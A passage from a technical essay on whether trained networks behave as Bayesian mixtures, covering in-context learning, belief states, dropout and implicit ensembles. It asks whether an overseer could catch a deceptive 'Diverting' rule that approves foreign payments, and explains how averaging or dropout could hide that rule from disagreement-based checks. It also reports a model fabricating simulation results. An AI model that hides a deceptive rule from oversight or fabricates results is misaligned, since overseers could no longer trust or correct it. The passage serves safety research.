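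Lake and colleagues checked the method on the distilled network, where they knew which hypothesis had generated each game. They used 1,600 games, half from mathematical hypotheses and half from intervals, and counted a success when the true hypothesis received the largest fitted weight. The method succeeded for 97.1% of the mathematical games and 1.9% of the interval games. They expected the low success rate for intervals because neighboring intervals make almost the same predictions. In a second task, with logical rules about colored shapes, the method identified the right rule 99.2% of the time.

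These conditions favored recovery. The network had learned to imitate a known mixture, and the researchers supplied the candidate hypotheses from that mixture. They kept only the mathematical games in which the Bayesian model ranked the true hypothesis first. In the logical task, they compared the true rule only with the other rules in the test, although the full space of rules is unbounded. They checked only which hypothesis ranked first, not whether the fitted weights matched the posterior.

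Lake and colleagues acknowledge that the fit may miss hypotheses the network acquired in later training. When they refitted the Bayesian model's prior to the same human data, the model predicted new answers much worse than the network did, which is some evidence that the network acquired more than new weights on existing hypotheses.

An overseer looking for a deceptive hypothesis would have a harder task. That hypothesis might not be on the list, in which case the fit would attribute its influence to other candidates or to noise. Even if Diverting were on the list, queries about domestic payments could not distinguish it from Careful. The procedure discards candidates that duplicate another's predictions, so it might drop either one.

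### What would count as a real component

The simplest way to get real components is to build them in. *Investigating maximum likelihood based training of infinite mixtures for uncertainty quantification* (Däubener and Fischer, 2020) describes ensembles, dropout and Bayesian neural networks as mixtures in which each component is one setting of the weights or one pattern of dropped units. Running a component alone gives its prediction. For a network without built-in components, evidence of components has to come from joint predictions or from the network's internals.

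In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open language models with sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between unseen states and emit symbols. The best prediction of the next symbol depends on the probability of each hidden state, but the next-symbol probabilities generally don't determine the state probabilities. A linear function of the models' activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output, recovered the state probabilities with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99 (where 1 is a perfect fit). So the activations can contain state probabilities that can't be recovered from a single prediction.

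A network may not use the mixture weights that can be found in its activations. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026), a belief could still be read from a model's upper layers even where editing it did not steer the answer. A causal test changes the supposed weights and checks whether the output changes as the mixture formula requires. When Balcells and colleagues wrote the correct state probabilities into the activations, predictions stayed about as good, but writing in unrelated probabilities made them much worse. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports that partial edits led to intermediate predictions, as expected if the network computes its output from the weights.

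In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained networks with 4,051 parameters on groups of three symbols, one for a cause and two for its effects, in random order. If each effect matches the cause 80% of the time, one "plus" effect makes a "plus" cause 80% likely. A second "plus" effect raises this to 94%, while a "minus" as the second effect brings it back to 50%. They found a direction in the activations that tracked this probability. When they edited the activations along this direction, the joint distribution over the symbols shifted as Bayes' rule predicts.

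Tests of a network's internals can also fail to single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched a tiny network that computes whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They found 85 parts that each performed this computation perfectly, and each part had more than 500 valid interpretations on average.

Causal tests can also become too permissive. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if researchers may use an arbitrarily complex map between the two. With such maps, they got perfect match scores on a language task even for untrained networks. Researchers therefore need to restrict the map before running the test, for instance to linear functions.

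The beliefs edited in these experiments are about what produced the sequence in the prompt, such as whether it came from a lawyer or a tenant. To find competing rules for generalizing, a test would have to isolate components that each make predictions across inputs, including inputs unlike the training data.

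## Do language models update on their context as a mixture would?

Language models can pick up a task from examples in a prompt while their parameters stay fixed. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability as the continuation of "Marie Curie was", although the prompt never states that the task is naming nationalities. This ability, called in-context learning, resembles how a mixture updates. Several tasks could explain the prompt, and each example shifts weight towards the tasks that predict it well.

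### Inferring the task from examples

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned this resemblance into a theory. They suppose that each training document comes from a hidden concept, such as the format of a short biography, and that each concept is a hidden Markov model over words. The training data are then a mixture of such models, and a network that predicts the data perfectly must satisfy

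p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

A concept's share of the training documents acts as its prior weight, and the prompt supplies the evidence. Suppose documents that pair names with occupations are 100 times as common as documents that pair names with nationalities, but each example in the prompt is 10 times as probable under "nationality". After two examples the two concepts have equal weight, and after four "nationality" has 100 times the weight of "occupation".

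Real prompts complicate this because they jump between examples, as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", in a way that an ordinary biography does not, so the whole prompt is improbable under every concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the most probable output still becomes the right one as examples accumulate, if the information each example carries about the concept outweighs the distortion from the jumps. They also assume that the right concept is in the family, which is the coverage requirement again.

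In experiments on a small synthetic dataset, in-context accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples and depended on the concept structure of the training data. Two other results fit the theory less well. Accuracy varied with the order of the examples, and larger networks learned better in context than smaller ones with the same training loss. The theory describes a perfect predictor of a mixture, so it doesn't establish how closely a trained network approximates one.

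### Beliefs inside the network

A predictor that has identified a source with hidden states must also infer which state the source is in. For example, a source might repeat a cycle of three symbols: a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each position in the cycle a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol observed is a 1, the random bit comes next with probability 2/3 and a new cycle starts with probability 1/3. A second 1 reveals the position in the cycle, because only the fixed 1 followed by a random 1 produces two in a row.

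In general, if η lists the probabilities of the hidden states and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting symbol x while moving from one state to another, the updated belief is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

Different beliefs can give the same next prediction. After "0, 1", the observer knows that the random bit is next. After "1, 0", the observer considers the next symbol equally likely to be the 0 that starts a cycle or the fixed 1. Both beliefs give the next symbol even odds, but the symbol after that is certain to be 0 following "0, 1" and has a 25% chance of being 0 following "1, 0".

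Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for these beliefs inside transformers, the type of network behind most language models. For a source with three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal. A linear map from the residual stream, the 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to, reproduced that fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the map sent every input to the center of the triangle.

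A harder source had 36 distinct beliefs, many of which gave the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between beliefs in the network matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The network had therefore kept information that was not needed to predict the next symbol.

A network may update on its context as a mixture would without having a weight for each complete hypothesis. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five hidden sources whose outputs they merged into single symbols. A belief about all five sources together needs 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need ten, and the networks used about ten. Separate beliefs leave out correlations between sources. For example, if two hidden switches are either both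 on or both off, separate beliefs give each switch a 50% chance of being on but don't record that the two match. When the sources interacted, so that separate beliefs made predictions worse, the networks still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions slowly. *Beliefs in feedback* also reports separate beliefs for two sources that influence each other. A linear map recovered these beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992.

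Unlike those networks, which trained on the sources themselves, the open language models that Balcells and colleagues tested had to both identify an unfamiliar source from the prompt and track its state. Each prompt contained 20,000 symbols from one of 40 sources, 30 of them newly designed. Prediction error fell over the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols and then leveled off. In a typical case, the final predictions of Qwen3.5-9B were about as accurate as those of an ideal predictor that sees only the last three to five symbols, although the model's activations contained more information than those symbols provide. The researchers could not establish whether this extra information affects predictions beyond the next symbol. They had also chosen sources that the models could predict well.

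There is less evidence from ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search of pretrained language models for groups of features arranged like the corners of a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. A group can form this shape without encoding a mixture if each feature responds to a different range of one variable. Only one group showed evidence of a mixture in both predictive tests and interventions.

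### A test on the model's own samples

If a model infers a task by Bayes' rule, it cannot learn anything about the task from data it has generated itself. Suppose that three of four patients have recovered and that a Bayesian learner started with every recovery rate equally likely. Its forecast for the fifth patient is 2/3. If it samples a recovery, its next forecast rises to 5/7, and if it samples a failure, its next forecast falls to 4/7. The average is

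2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3

so on average the imaginary patient changes nothing. A predictor that moved to 0.8 after a sampled recovery and to 0.5 after a sampled failure would average 0.7. Its forecast would have drifted upwards without any new evidence. The absence of such drift is the martingale property, which exchangeability requires.

Falck and colleagues tested the property on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several GPT models. They gave a model real data, let it generate many continuations and compared the results with those of a standard Bayesian model. In one check, they compared average values early and late in the continuations. In another, they tested whether a sampled value was as strongly correlated with distant later values as with the next one.

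| Task | Real data points | Generated data points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coin | 50 | 25 | Most models pass; GPT-4 is the main exception |
| Biased coin | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by all models except GPT-3.5 |
| Symptoms and disease, in words | 80 | 40 | Violations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

GPT-3.5 also departed from the Bayesian prediction with other settings of the bell-curve task. In a further check, uncertainty about the coin shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 as real data accumulated, while Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to that rate.

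Violations in long continuations could come from small errors that accumulate. Falck and colleagues note that a model might have a small chance of leaving the task at each step. If that chance is 1%, the model has a 22% chance of leaving within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. The bell-curve results are harder to explain this way, because the continuations were only half as long as the data.

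The test rules out only mixtures whose components generate each data point independently. A mixture of hidden Markov models, as in the theory of Xie and colleagues, can fail the test while following Bayes' rule exactly, because the probabilities its components assign depend on the order of the data. Order doesn't matter in the coin and patient tasks, so a model that had identified the right task should pass.

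### How much the violations matter

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that transformers are not exactly exchangeable and ask how much this reduces predictive accuracy. They measure how much higher a model's log loss is than a Bayesian predictor's, in bits per prediction. The researchers mixed a 1% uniform distribution into the models' predictions. After 256 examples of a two-symbol task, the extra loss was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the 14B version.

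With so many examples, the test is easy, because counting frequencies gives nearly the same prediction as Bayes' rule. With four examples of a four-symbol task, the 7B model's prediction, averaged over orderings, still diverged from the Bayesian one by 0.12 bits. It was much closer to the Bayesian prediction than to raw frequencies, which give unseen symbols zero probability.

Chlon and colleagues attribute the effect of order to positional encoding, the signal that marks each symbol's position. They trained small transformers on coin tosses and found that reordering the tosses changed the predictions slightly in models with this signal, but by no more than rounding error in models without it.

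A model with a small average loss forecasts well, but this is not enough for a mixture guarantee, which concerns rare harmful actions. If a Bayesian predictor gives an action a probability of 0.1% and the model gives it 1.7%, the model makes the action 17 times as likely, but its extra loss is still below 0.02 bits.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested the martingale property on multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list of earlier answers with ones the model had given independently reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning the model to match its own later predictions.

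A settled average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The average can also settle on the wrong value. On one commonsense benchmark, repeated answering was right on 50% of questions when the list of earlier answers started empty, compared with 78% when the researchers asked each question once. Starting the list with five independent answers brought accuracy back to 78%. The researchers suggest that the model's recent answers influence its next prediction. Such feedback could make the average stable even if the model isn't inferring which answer is true.

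Newer models can also apply Bayes' rule explicitly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight classes of protein and gave models the prior weights, the probabilities of each experimental result and the results so far. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability by the last experiment than an ideal Bayesian experimenter did. With it, newer models came close to the exact posterior. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it had no tools, but matched the ideal experimenter when it could run code.

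Here the prompt gives the model an explicit list of hypotheses. An overseer can inspect the separate predictions and weights because they appear in the prompt and the written reasoning. But the hypotheses are about proteins, not about how the model reads the prompt or carries out the calculation.

A model's stated beliefs also may not persist between conversations. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events and looked for bets that would together lose money whatever happened. For example, someone who gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must occur, would pay 1.1 for bets that return 1. When the researchers asked about each event in a separate conversation, more than half of the sets of answers were exploitable for almost every combination of model and probability rule. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini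 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

### Weights that the prompt does not change

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) study hypotheses that are rival ways of generalizing from the training tasks, rather than possible sources of the text in the prompt, as in the work discussed so far. They trained small transformers on known mixtures of tasks. In one setting, each task is an urn with its own proportions of colored balls, and the network predicts the next ball from the balls already drawn. The networks' behavior mostly lay between that of two ideal Bayesian predictors, a memorizing one that considers only the urns used in training and a generalizing one that considers every possible urn.

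Suppose a network was trained on two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and is then tested on a new urn with 60% red. The table shows the probability that the next ball is red under each predictor and under two ways of combining them, starting from equal weights.

| Draws so far | Memorizing | Generalizing | Combined, fixed weights | Combined, weights updated on the draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
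| 6 red of 10 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 60 red of 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The memorizing predictor follows Bayes' rule exactly and becomes nearly certain of the wrong urn, because the right one is not on its list. A mixture that kept updating its weights on the two predictors would correct this, because after 100 draws the evidence favors the generalizing predictor by more than 8,000 to one.

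The formula that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to their networks has fixed weights:

prediction = σ(η) × memorizing prediction + (1 − σ(η)) × generalizing prediction

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

The function σ turns the log odds η into a weight between 0 and 1. N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in training loss, and ΔK is a penalty for its extra complexity. The penalty depends on β, which is fitted along with α and γ. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the advantage in loss and the network generalizes. With more steps, the advantage can outweigh the penalty, and the network shifts towards memorizing. Training on more tasks increases the penalty and delays the shift.

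With only three fitted parameters per setting, the formula closely predicted the networks' outputs. The mean R² was 0.97 on linear regression tasks, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 in the urn setting. Some tasks may need more predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues note that Park and others identified four in networks trained on a mixture of Markov chains.

These two predictors are the closest match so far to Careful and Diverting, since both do well on familiar tasks but differ on new ones. But η doesn't depend on the prompt, so draws from a new urn would not change the weights that training set on the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula to prompts from the training tasks and left extending it to new tasks for later work. The fit also doesn't show that a network contains two separate predictors, because the researchers calculated both predictions themselves.

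In-context learning, at best, partly meets the three requirements, and only for possible sources of the current text. In controlled experiments, researchers know the sources and can calculate a separate prediction for each, but nobody has a list of the sources for ordinary prompts. The weights on these sources can last through one conversation, but the inconsistent bets suggest that they do not carry over to the next. Coverage depends on the training data, as the new urn shows.

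*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes the same division between training and prompt, in which a model learns its space of concepts during pretraining and prompts then evoke them. In the payment example, a network that had learned Diverting might correctly infer which of several managers is deciding and still give the foreign payment a 0.9 chance of approval under every manager. These estimates would agree completely, so a minimum rule applied to the managers would not lead to a query.

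## Do the subnetworks made by dropout form a committee?

A safe learner needs competing rules that come from training rather than from the prompt. Dropout, a widely used training technique, appears to produce a very large number of them.

Before each training step, dropout switches off each unit in certain layers with a fixed probability p, the drop rate. The step then updates only the smaller network that remains. The pattern of units left on is called a mask, and each step uses new masks. *STLM Engineering Report* (2024) describes this as sampling and training a smaller network, so that the full network approximates a large ensemble.

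A network with D units subject to dropout has 2^D masks, each defining a subnetwork. *Ensemble Model Patching* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) counts about 2^10,000 subnetworks in a network with 100 layers of 100 units, which has roughly a million parameters. An ordinary ensemble of five such networks has about five million parameters.

The subnetworks made by dropout are far from independent, because any two that include the same connection use the same weight for it. Training also samples only a tiny fraction of the possible subnetworks, so nearly all of them use weights learned while training others. Chang and colleagues note that an ordinary ensemble can express a more flexible range of networks, even though it has far fewer members.

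### Reading the spread as uncertainty

Developers normally switch dropout off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on and running the network many times on the same input, with a new mask each time. The method, called Monte Carlo dropout, uses the average of the outputs as the prediction and their variance as a measure of uncertainty about the weights. Gal and Ghahramani suggest that a program sorting letters by zip code could pass letters with uncertain predictions to a person, which amounts to querying that person.

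Their justification uses variational inference, a way to approximate the posterior. It takes a family of simpler distributions q over the weights and looks for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. In their family, the weights leaving each unit either take learned values or are all zero, with probability p of being zero. The quantity to minimize is

−(average log probability of the data under q) + KL(q ‖ prior)

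Drawing a random mask for each example gives an estimate of the first term. The second term is approximately a penalty on squared weights. Together they match the usual dropout loss, so by this argument, training with dropout is already approximate Bayesian inference, and each mask gives a sample from the approximate posterior.

In one test, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and used them to predict values far outside the range of the data. With dropout off, a network predicted an implausible value with high confidence. Leaving dropout on still gave an implausible prediction, but the outputs varied widely, a sign that the prediction was unreliable.

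### What the variance depends on

The variance is easy to calculate for a single linear layer with weights wᵢ and inputs xᵢ. Let zᵢ be 1 if input i stays on and 0 if it is off. Dividing by 1 − p keeps the average output the same as without dropout:

output = Σ zᵢ wᵢ xᵢ / (1 − p)

Each zᵢ has variance p(1 − p), and the zᵢ are independent, so their contributions to the variance add up:

variance = Σ (wᵢ xᵢ)² p(1 − p) / (1 − p)² = [p / (1 − p)] × Σ (wᵢ xᵢ)²

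The formula for the variance does not include the number of training examples. Suppose the layer estimates the average of some quantity as 5, with 100 inputs that each contribute 0.05. The squares of these contributions sum to 0.25. At a drop rate of 0.1, the variance is 0.25/9, or about 0.028, and the standard deviation is about 0.17. The table compares this result with a Bayesian estimate that starts from a very broad prior and uses measurements whose noise has a standard deviation of 1.

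| Measurements | Bayesian standard deviation | Dropout standard deviation, same weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.17 |

The standard deviation from dropout depends instead on the size of the estimate. It would be 1.7 if the layer estimated 50 in the same way, and zero if the layer estimated zero, even after a single measurement.

### Osband's objection and the defense

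Ian Osband has argued on these grounds that dropout is a poor approximation to a posterior. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves a version of this argument that allows for retraining and holds for any architecture. If every training example appears a thousand times instead of once, the average loss is unchanged, so the best weights and the spread over masks are unchanged too. The proof keeps the weight penalty constant, whereas in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation it weakens as data accumulate. In the example above, weakening the penalty would make the problem slightly worse, because it allows larger weights and therefore a larger variance.

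Osband and colleagues use two slot machines, one of which pays out slightly more often, to show the harm this can do. An agent draws a mask before each play and picks the machine that looks better under it. Some masks switch off all the units that favor the better machine, and the probability of drawing one of these masks never falls, so the agent's losses grow in proportion to the number of plays. With a reasonable posterior, the losses would grow only logarithmically. A learner that queried whenever masks disagreed would have a similar problem, because its queries might not become rarer with experience, whereas those of Cohen and colleagues' imitator do.

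The defense is that p should change with the data. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, concede that a fixed rate is degenerate, because the network could then remove its uncertainty only by setting its weights to zero. They learn p along with the weights. One term in their loss pulls p towards 0.5, but it is divided by the number of examples, so its effect weakens as the dataset grows. On points scattered around a straight line, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 with 10 points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the measured uncertainty about the weights also fell.

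This answers the claim that dropout can never respond to the amount of data, but the rate itself responds only weakly. For fixed weights, the factor p/(1 − p) falls from 1 to between 0.25 and 0.67, while a thousand times as much data would cut the variance of the Bayesian estimate in the table a thousandfold. Osband and colleagues note that learning the rate improves the approximation in the limit, but with no guarantee of how fast. In their exploration tasks, dropout failed on the larger problems even after they tuned the rate.

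*Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's thesis, proves that in linear regression the best drop rate goes to zero with unlimited data, as the defense requires. The chapter also describes a deep network that scored better on the variational objective with a drop rate of 0.5 than with no dropout, but predicted test data worse. One explanation Gal considers is that the drop rate may be part of the model, in which case changing it would change the model being approximated rather than improve the approximation.

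### Whether the method is Bayesian

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) similarly conclude in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that Monte Carlo dropout is not Bayesian. In their reading, dropout adds an on-off variable to every weight, with a prior probability that the user chooses. A Bayesian would update that probability on the data, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps sampling from the prior and fits only a single best setting of the weights.

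The positions of the resulting hypotheses are therefore an artifact of the method. If training gives two weights the values 3 and 2, the four masks yield (3, 2), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0), even if the data also support other settings. In one of Le Folgoc and colleagues' tests, the true model had ten weights and matched none of the 1,024 masked models, so the method gave it a probability of zero. Any finite list of real-valued settings, including an ensemble, will almost certainly miss the exact truth, so this is a weaker criticism than the fact that the method never uses the data to weight one mask over another.

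In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani found a further flaw in the theory. The variational objective is ill-defined because dropout puts all its probability on isolated points, which have zero probability under a continuous posterior. *Deep Insights* repairs this by using a prior over only the finitely many numbers that a computer can represent. This makes the objective meaningful but does not change the masks' probabilities.

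### Where the masks disagree

The linear formula shows that the spread can also fail to be larger on inputs where rival rules conflict. If it were reliably larger there, its wrong size would matter less. Suppose a model scores payments by two signs: the payee is domestic, and the payee is on an approved list. In the training data, either both signs are present and the right score is 1, or both are absent and it is 0. Two rules, each using one sign, fit the data perfectly. With a drop rate of 0.1 on the two inputs and no weight penalty, the dropout loss is lowest when each sign has a weight of 0.47.

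| Payment | Equal mixture of the two rules: average score | Standard deviation | Dropout: average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs present | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| Only one sign present | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.16 |

The rules in the mixture give the same answer on familiar payments and different answers on the new one. But predictions vary more across dropout masks on the familiar payments, because the variance sums the squared contributions of every unit a payment activates. A learner that requested labels where this variance was high would therefore request them for routine payments before the doubtful one.

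Deep networks can behave differently, since their units compute their own features. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested small deep networks on curves with a gap in the training data. Two Bayesian methods became less certain inside the gap, but the spread of the dropout predictions stayed about the same everywhere. In a two-dimensional version, the dropout network made large errors in a region with no training data, yet its variance did not increase there. Pooling networks trained from several random starts restored the expected increase in uncertainty where data were missing. These were toy problems, and Djupskås and colleagues call for more experiments before anyone rejects the method.

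The carbon dioxide test was more favorable, but the result depended on the type of unit. Gal and Ghahramani plotted eight standard deviations for a network whose units level off at large inputs, to make its uncertainty visible, and two for the other models.

### Dropout in language models

Most large language models are not trained with dropout. GPT-2 used a rate of 0.1, according to *STLM Engineering Report*, but Llama 2 used none. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, explain that dropout is mainly meant to prevent overfitting, which is rarely a problem when a model sees each text only once. They trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with and without dropout, and the models without it predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering.

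Liu and colleagues also found that one method of editing facts worked better on models trained without dropout, though a second method showed no difference. They suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact. If so, dropout trains subnetworks to give the same answer using different copies, which makes them robust without making them competing hypotheses.

If a model was pretrained without dropout, the subnetworks created by switching off its units were never trained to work alone. Researchers therefore usually add dropout during fine-tuning, often inside a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights trained while the original ones stay frozen. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) uses a dropout rate of 0.1 in the adapter and runs each input 20 times. The dropout masks then change only the adapter, so the subnetworks all share the same pretrained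 weights.

*RewardUQ* (2026) describes a version that applies dropout just before a language model's output layer to estimate uncertainty about how good an answer is. That layer is linear, so the formula above gives the variance of each logit exactly. The subnetworks share every earlier computation and differ only in which final features they use.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) tested dropout on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which answered 50.0% of a set of mathematics problems correctly. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 11.9 percentage points, about twice that of the paper's own method. Its log loss was 2.10, compared with 0.51 to 0.72 for the paper's method on the models tested. Dropout needs less memory than an ensemble because it stores only one model.

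The evidence on ensembles is less direct but supports the same conclusion. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that ensembles consistently outperformed Bayesian neural networks in benchmarks from 2019 and 2020, and cites the explanation that common variational methods describe only the region around one solution. Dropout subnetworks share all of their training, and Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that members of language model ensembles disagree less the more of their training they share.

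### Masks as hypotheses

A fixed dropout mask defines a complete predictor. An overseer could store 100 masks, run the network with each one on a new request, and apply the minimum rule to the results. Dropout therefore meets the requirement of separate predictions, but each request takes 100 runs.

Dropout doesn't give its subnetworks lasting weights that reflect the evidence. A mask with k of D units off has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ᴰ⁻ᵏ before and after any evidence. One answer from the demonstrator was enough to remove Bad from the top set, but a mask whose subnetwork made the same mistake would remain as probable as before. Training on the answer might correct the mistake, but it would also alter every other subnetwork that uses the same parameters.

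The overseer could give the 100 stored masks lasting weights by applying Bayes' rule to them, but this would no longer be standard Monte Carlo dropout. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, instead learn a probability of keeping each component of an adapter. Because each component is kept or dropped independently, these probabilities cannot ensure that exactly one of two components is on. With both at 0.5, half the probability goes to masks that keep both or neither.

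Coverage is the hardest requirement to meet. In the network with 10,000 units and a drop rate of 0.1, the most probable mask keeps every unit on and has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵⁸. The threshold α would have to be even smaller, and Cohen and colleagues' bound on queries grows with the cube of 1/α. Many masks may make nearly the same predictions and could be counted as one hypothesis with far more weight, but the drop rate alone does not guarantee that any such group is correct. If training has produced Diverting, the masks may yield only thinned copies of it, and the dropout loss does not train any of them to forbid the foreign payment.

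## Can a trained network be split into different models by masks, adapters or late retraining?

Dropout chooses masks at random, without using the evidence. Researchers can instead search for masks, or small changes to the weights, that turn one trained network into several accurate models. This would be easier if the network already contained several predictors and its output blended them. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) hypothesizes that wide networks work this way, through "implicit ensembling", in which operations such as matrix multiplication average over a network's units much as an ensemble averages over its members.

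### How averaging hides disagreement

Separately trained networks tend to disagree less the wider they are, and implicit ensembling would explain why. Kirsch starts with an explicit case, in which researchers train many networks from different random starts and divide them into groups of M. Each group predicts with the average of its members. As M grows, every group's average approaches the same value, so the groups stop disagreeing, although the individual networks disagree as much as before. In terms of entropy,

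disagreement among all networks = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

Suppose training produces Careful two thirds of the time and Diverting the other third. The table shows the expected results when many such groups predict whether the manager will approve the payment to the unknown foreign account.

| Networks per group | Average chance of approval | Standard deviation between groups | Disagreement between groups | Disagreement within groups |
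|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.48 bits | 0 bits |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.05 bits | 0.43 bits |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.004 bits | 0.47 bits |

An overseer who compared groups of 100 networks would get about 0.37 from each group and see no sign that about a third of the networks in each are Diverting.

Kirsch demonstrated the effect with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. He grouped the networks in several ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12, and tested them on pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data. Larger groups disagreed less with each other, and their disagreement was slightly worse at separating house numbers from familiar pictures. Every grouping used the same 24 networks, so the decline came only from averaging within groups.

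For single networks the evidence is less direct. Kirsch trained sets of ten networks of various widths on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Wider networks disagreed less, with about the same accuracy. This is expected if wider networks are implicit ensembles, but they might also have learned more similar rules, and Kirsch accepts that other explanations are possible. Although disagreement shrank as width increased, it still ranked the inputs well and even became slightly better at picking out unfamiliar pictures of clothing.

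### Ten models from one network

Kirsch looked for predictors inside one of the widest digit networks by freezing its weights and training ten masks. In each layer, a mask selects rows and columns of the weight matrix, so each submodel is a smaller network built from the original weights. Gradient descent cannot adjust an on-off choice directly, so the method learns a probability of keeping each row and column. It minimizes the submodels' error on the training images and rewards differences between the masks.

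The ten submodels disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the original width. Kirsch takes this as support for his hypothesis, but it is weaker than it seems. The hypothesis implies that there is more disagreement hidden within a wide network than between separate wide networks, and the submodels disagreed slightly less than the separate networks did.

The original network was also better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The entropy of its output separated digits from clothing more reliably than the entropy of the submodels' average prediction. Kirsch speculates that the masks did not cover all the original weights.

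Kirsch extracted submodels from large vision models without training any masks. These models divide an image into a grid and average over the tiles before choosing a label. Removing the averaging gives a separate prediction for each tile, up to 49 in most of the models tested. Kirsch then checked how well the models did on the images where the tiles disagreed least. For the ResNet models with the largest grids, selecting images this way gave better accuracy and log loss overall than selecting them by the original model's entropy, but confidence matched accuracy less well. Rescaling the logits to correct the confidence helped the original model most. Kirsch calls the results "mixed but promising".

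Disagreement between tiles is a poor measure of disagreement between rules, because every tile's prediction comes from the same parameters and a single rule can produce different predictions for a patch of fur and a patch of grass.

### Do masks find hypotheses or make them?

Masks trained to differ can produce rival rules from a network that follows only one rule. Suppose a network scores payments by the two signs in the dropout example, a domestic payee and a payee on an approved list, which always occur together in the training data. It adds 0.5 for each sign and approves payments that score above 0.4.

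| Model | Both signs | Domestic only | Listed only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | Approve | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Mask that keeps "domestic" | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Mask that keeps "listed" | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |

All three models fit the training data perfectly. A search for accurate and diverse masks could return the two masked models, but the full network's rule, that either sign is enough, differs from both.

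The source of the rival rules hardly matters to a learner deciding whether to query, as long as the rules fit the evidence. In this example, comparing the masked models would lead the learner to query any payment with just one sign. This would be the right decision even if the true rule required both signs, a rule that no mask of this network produces.

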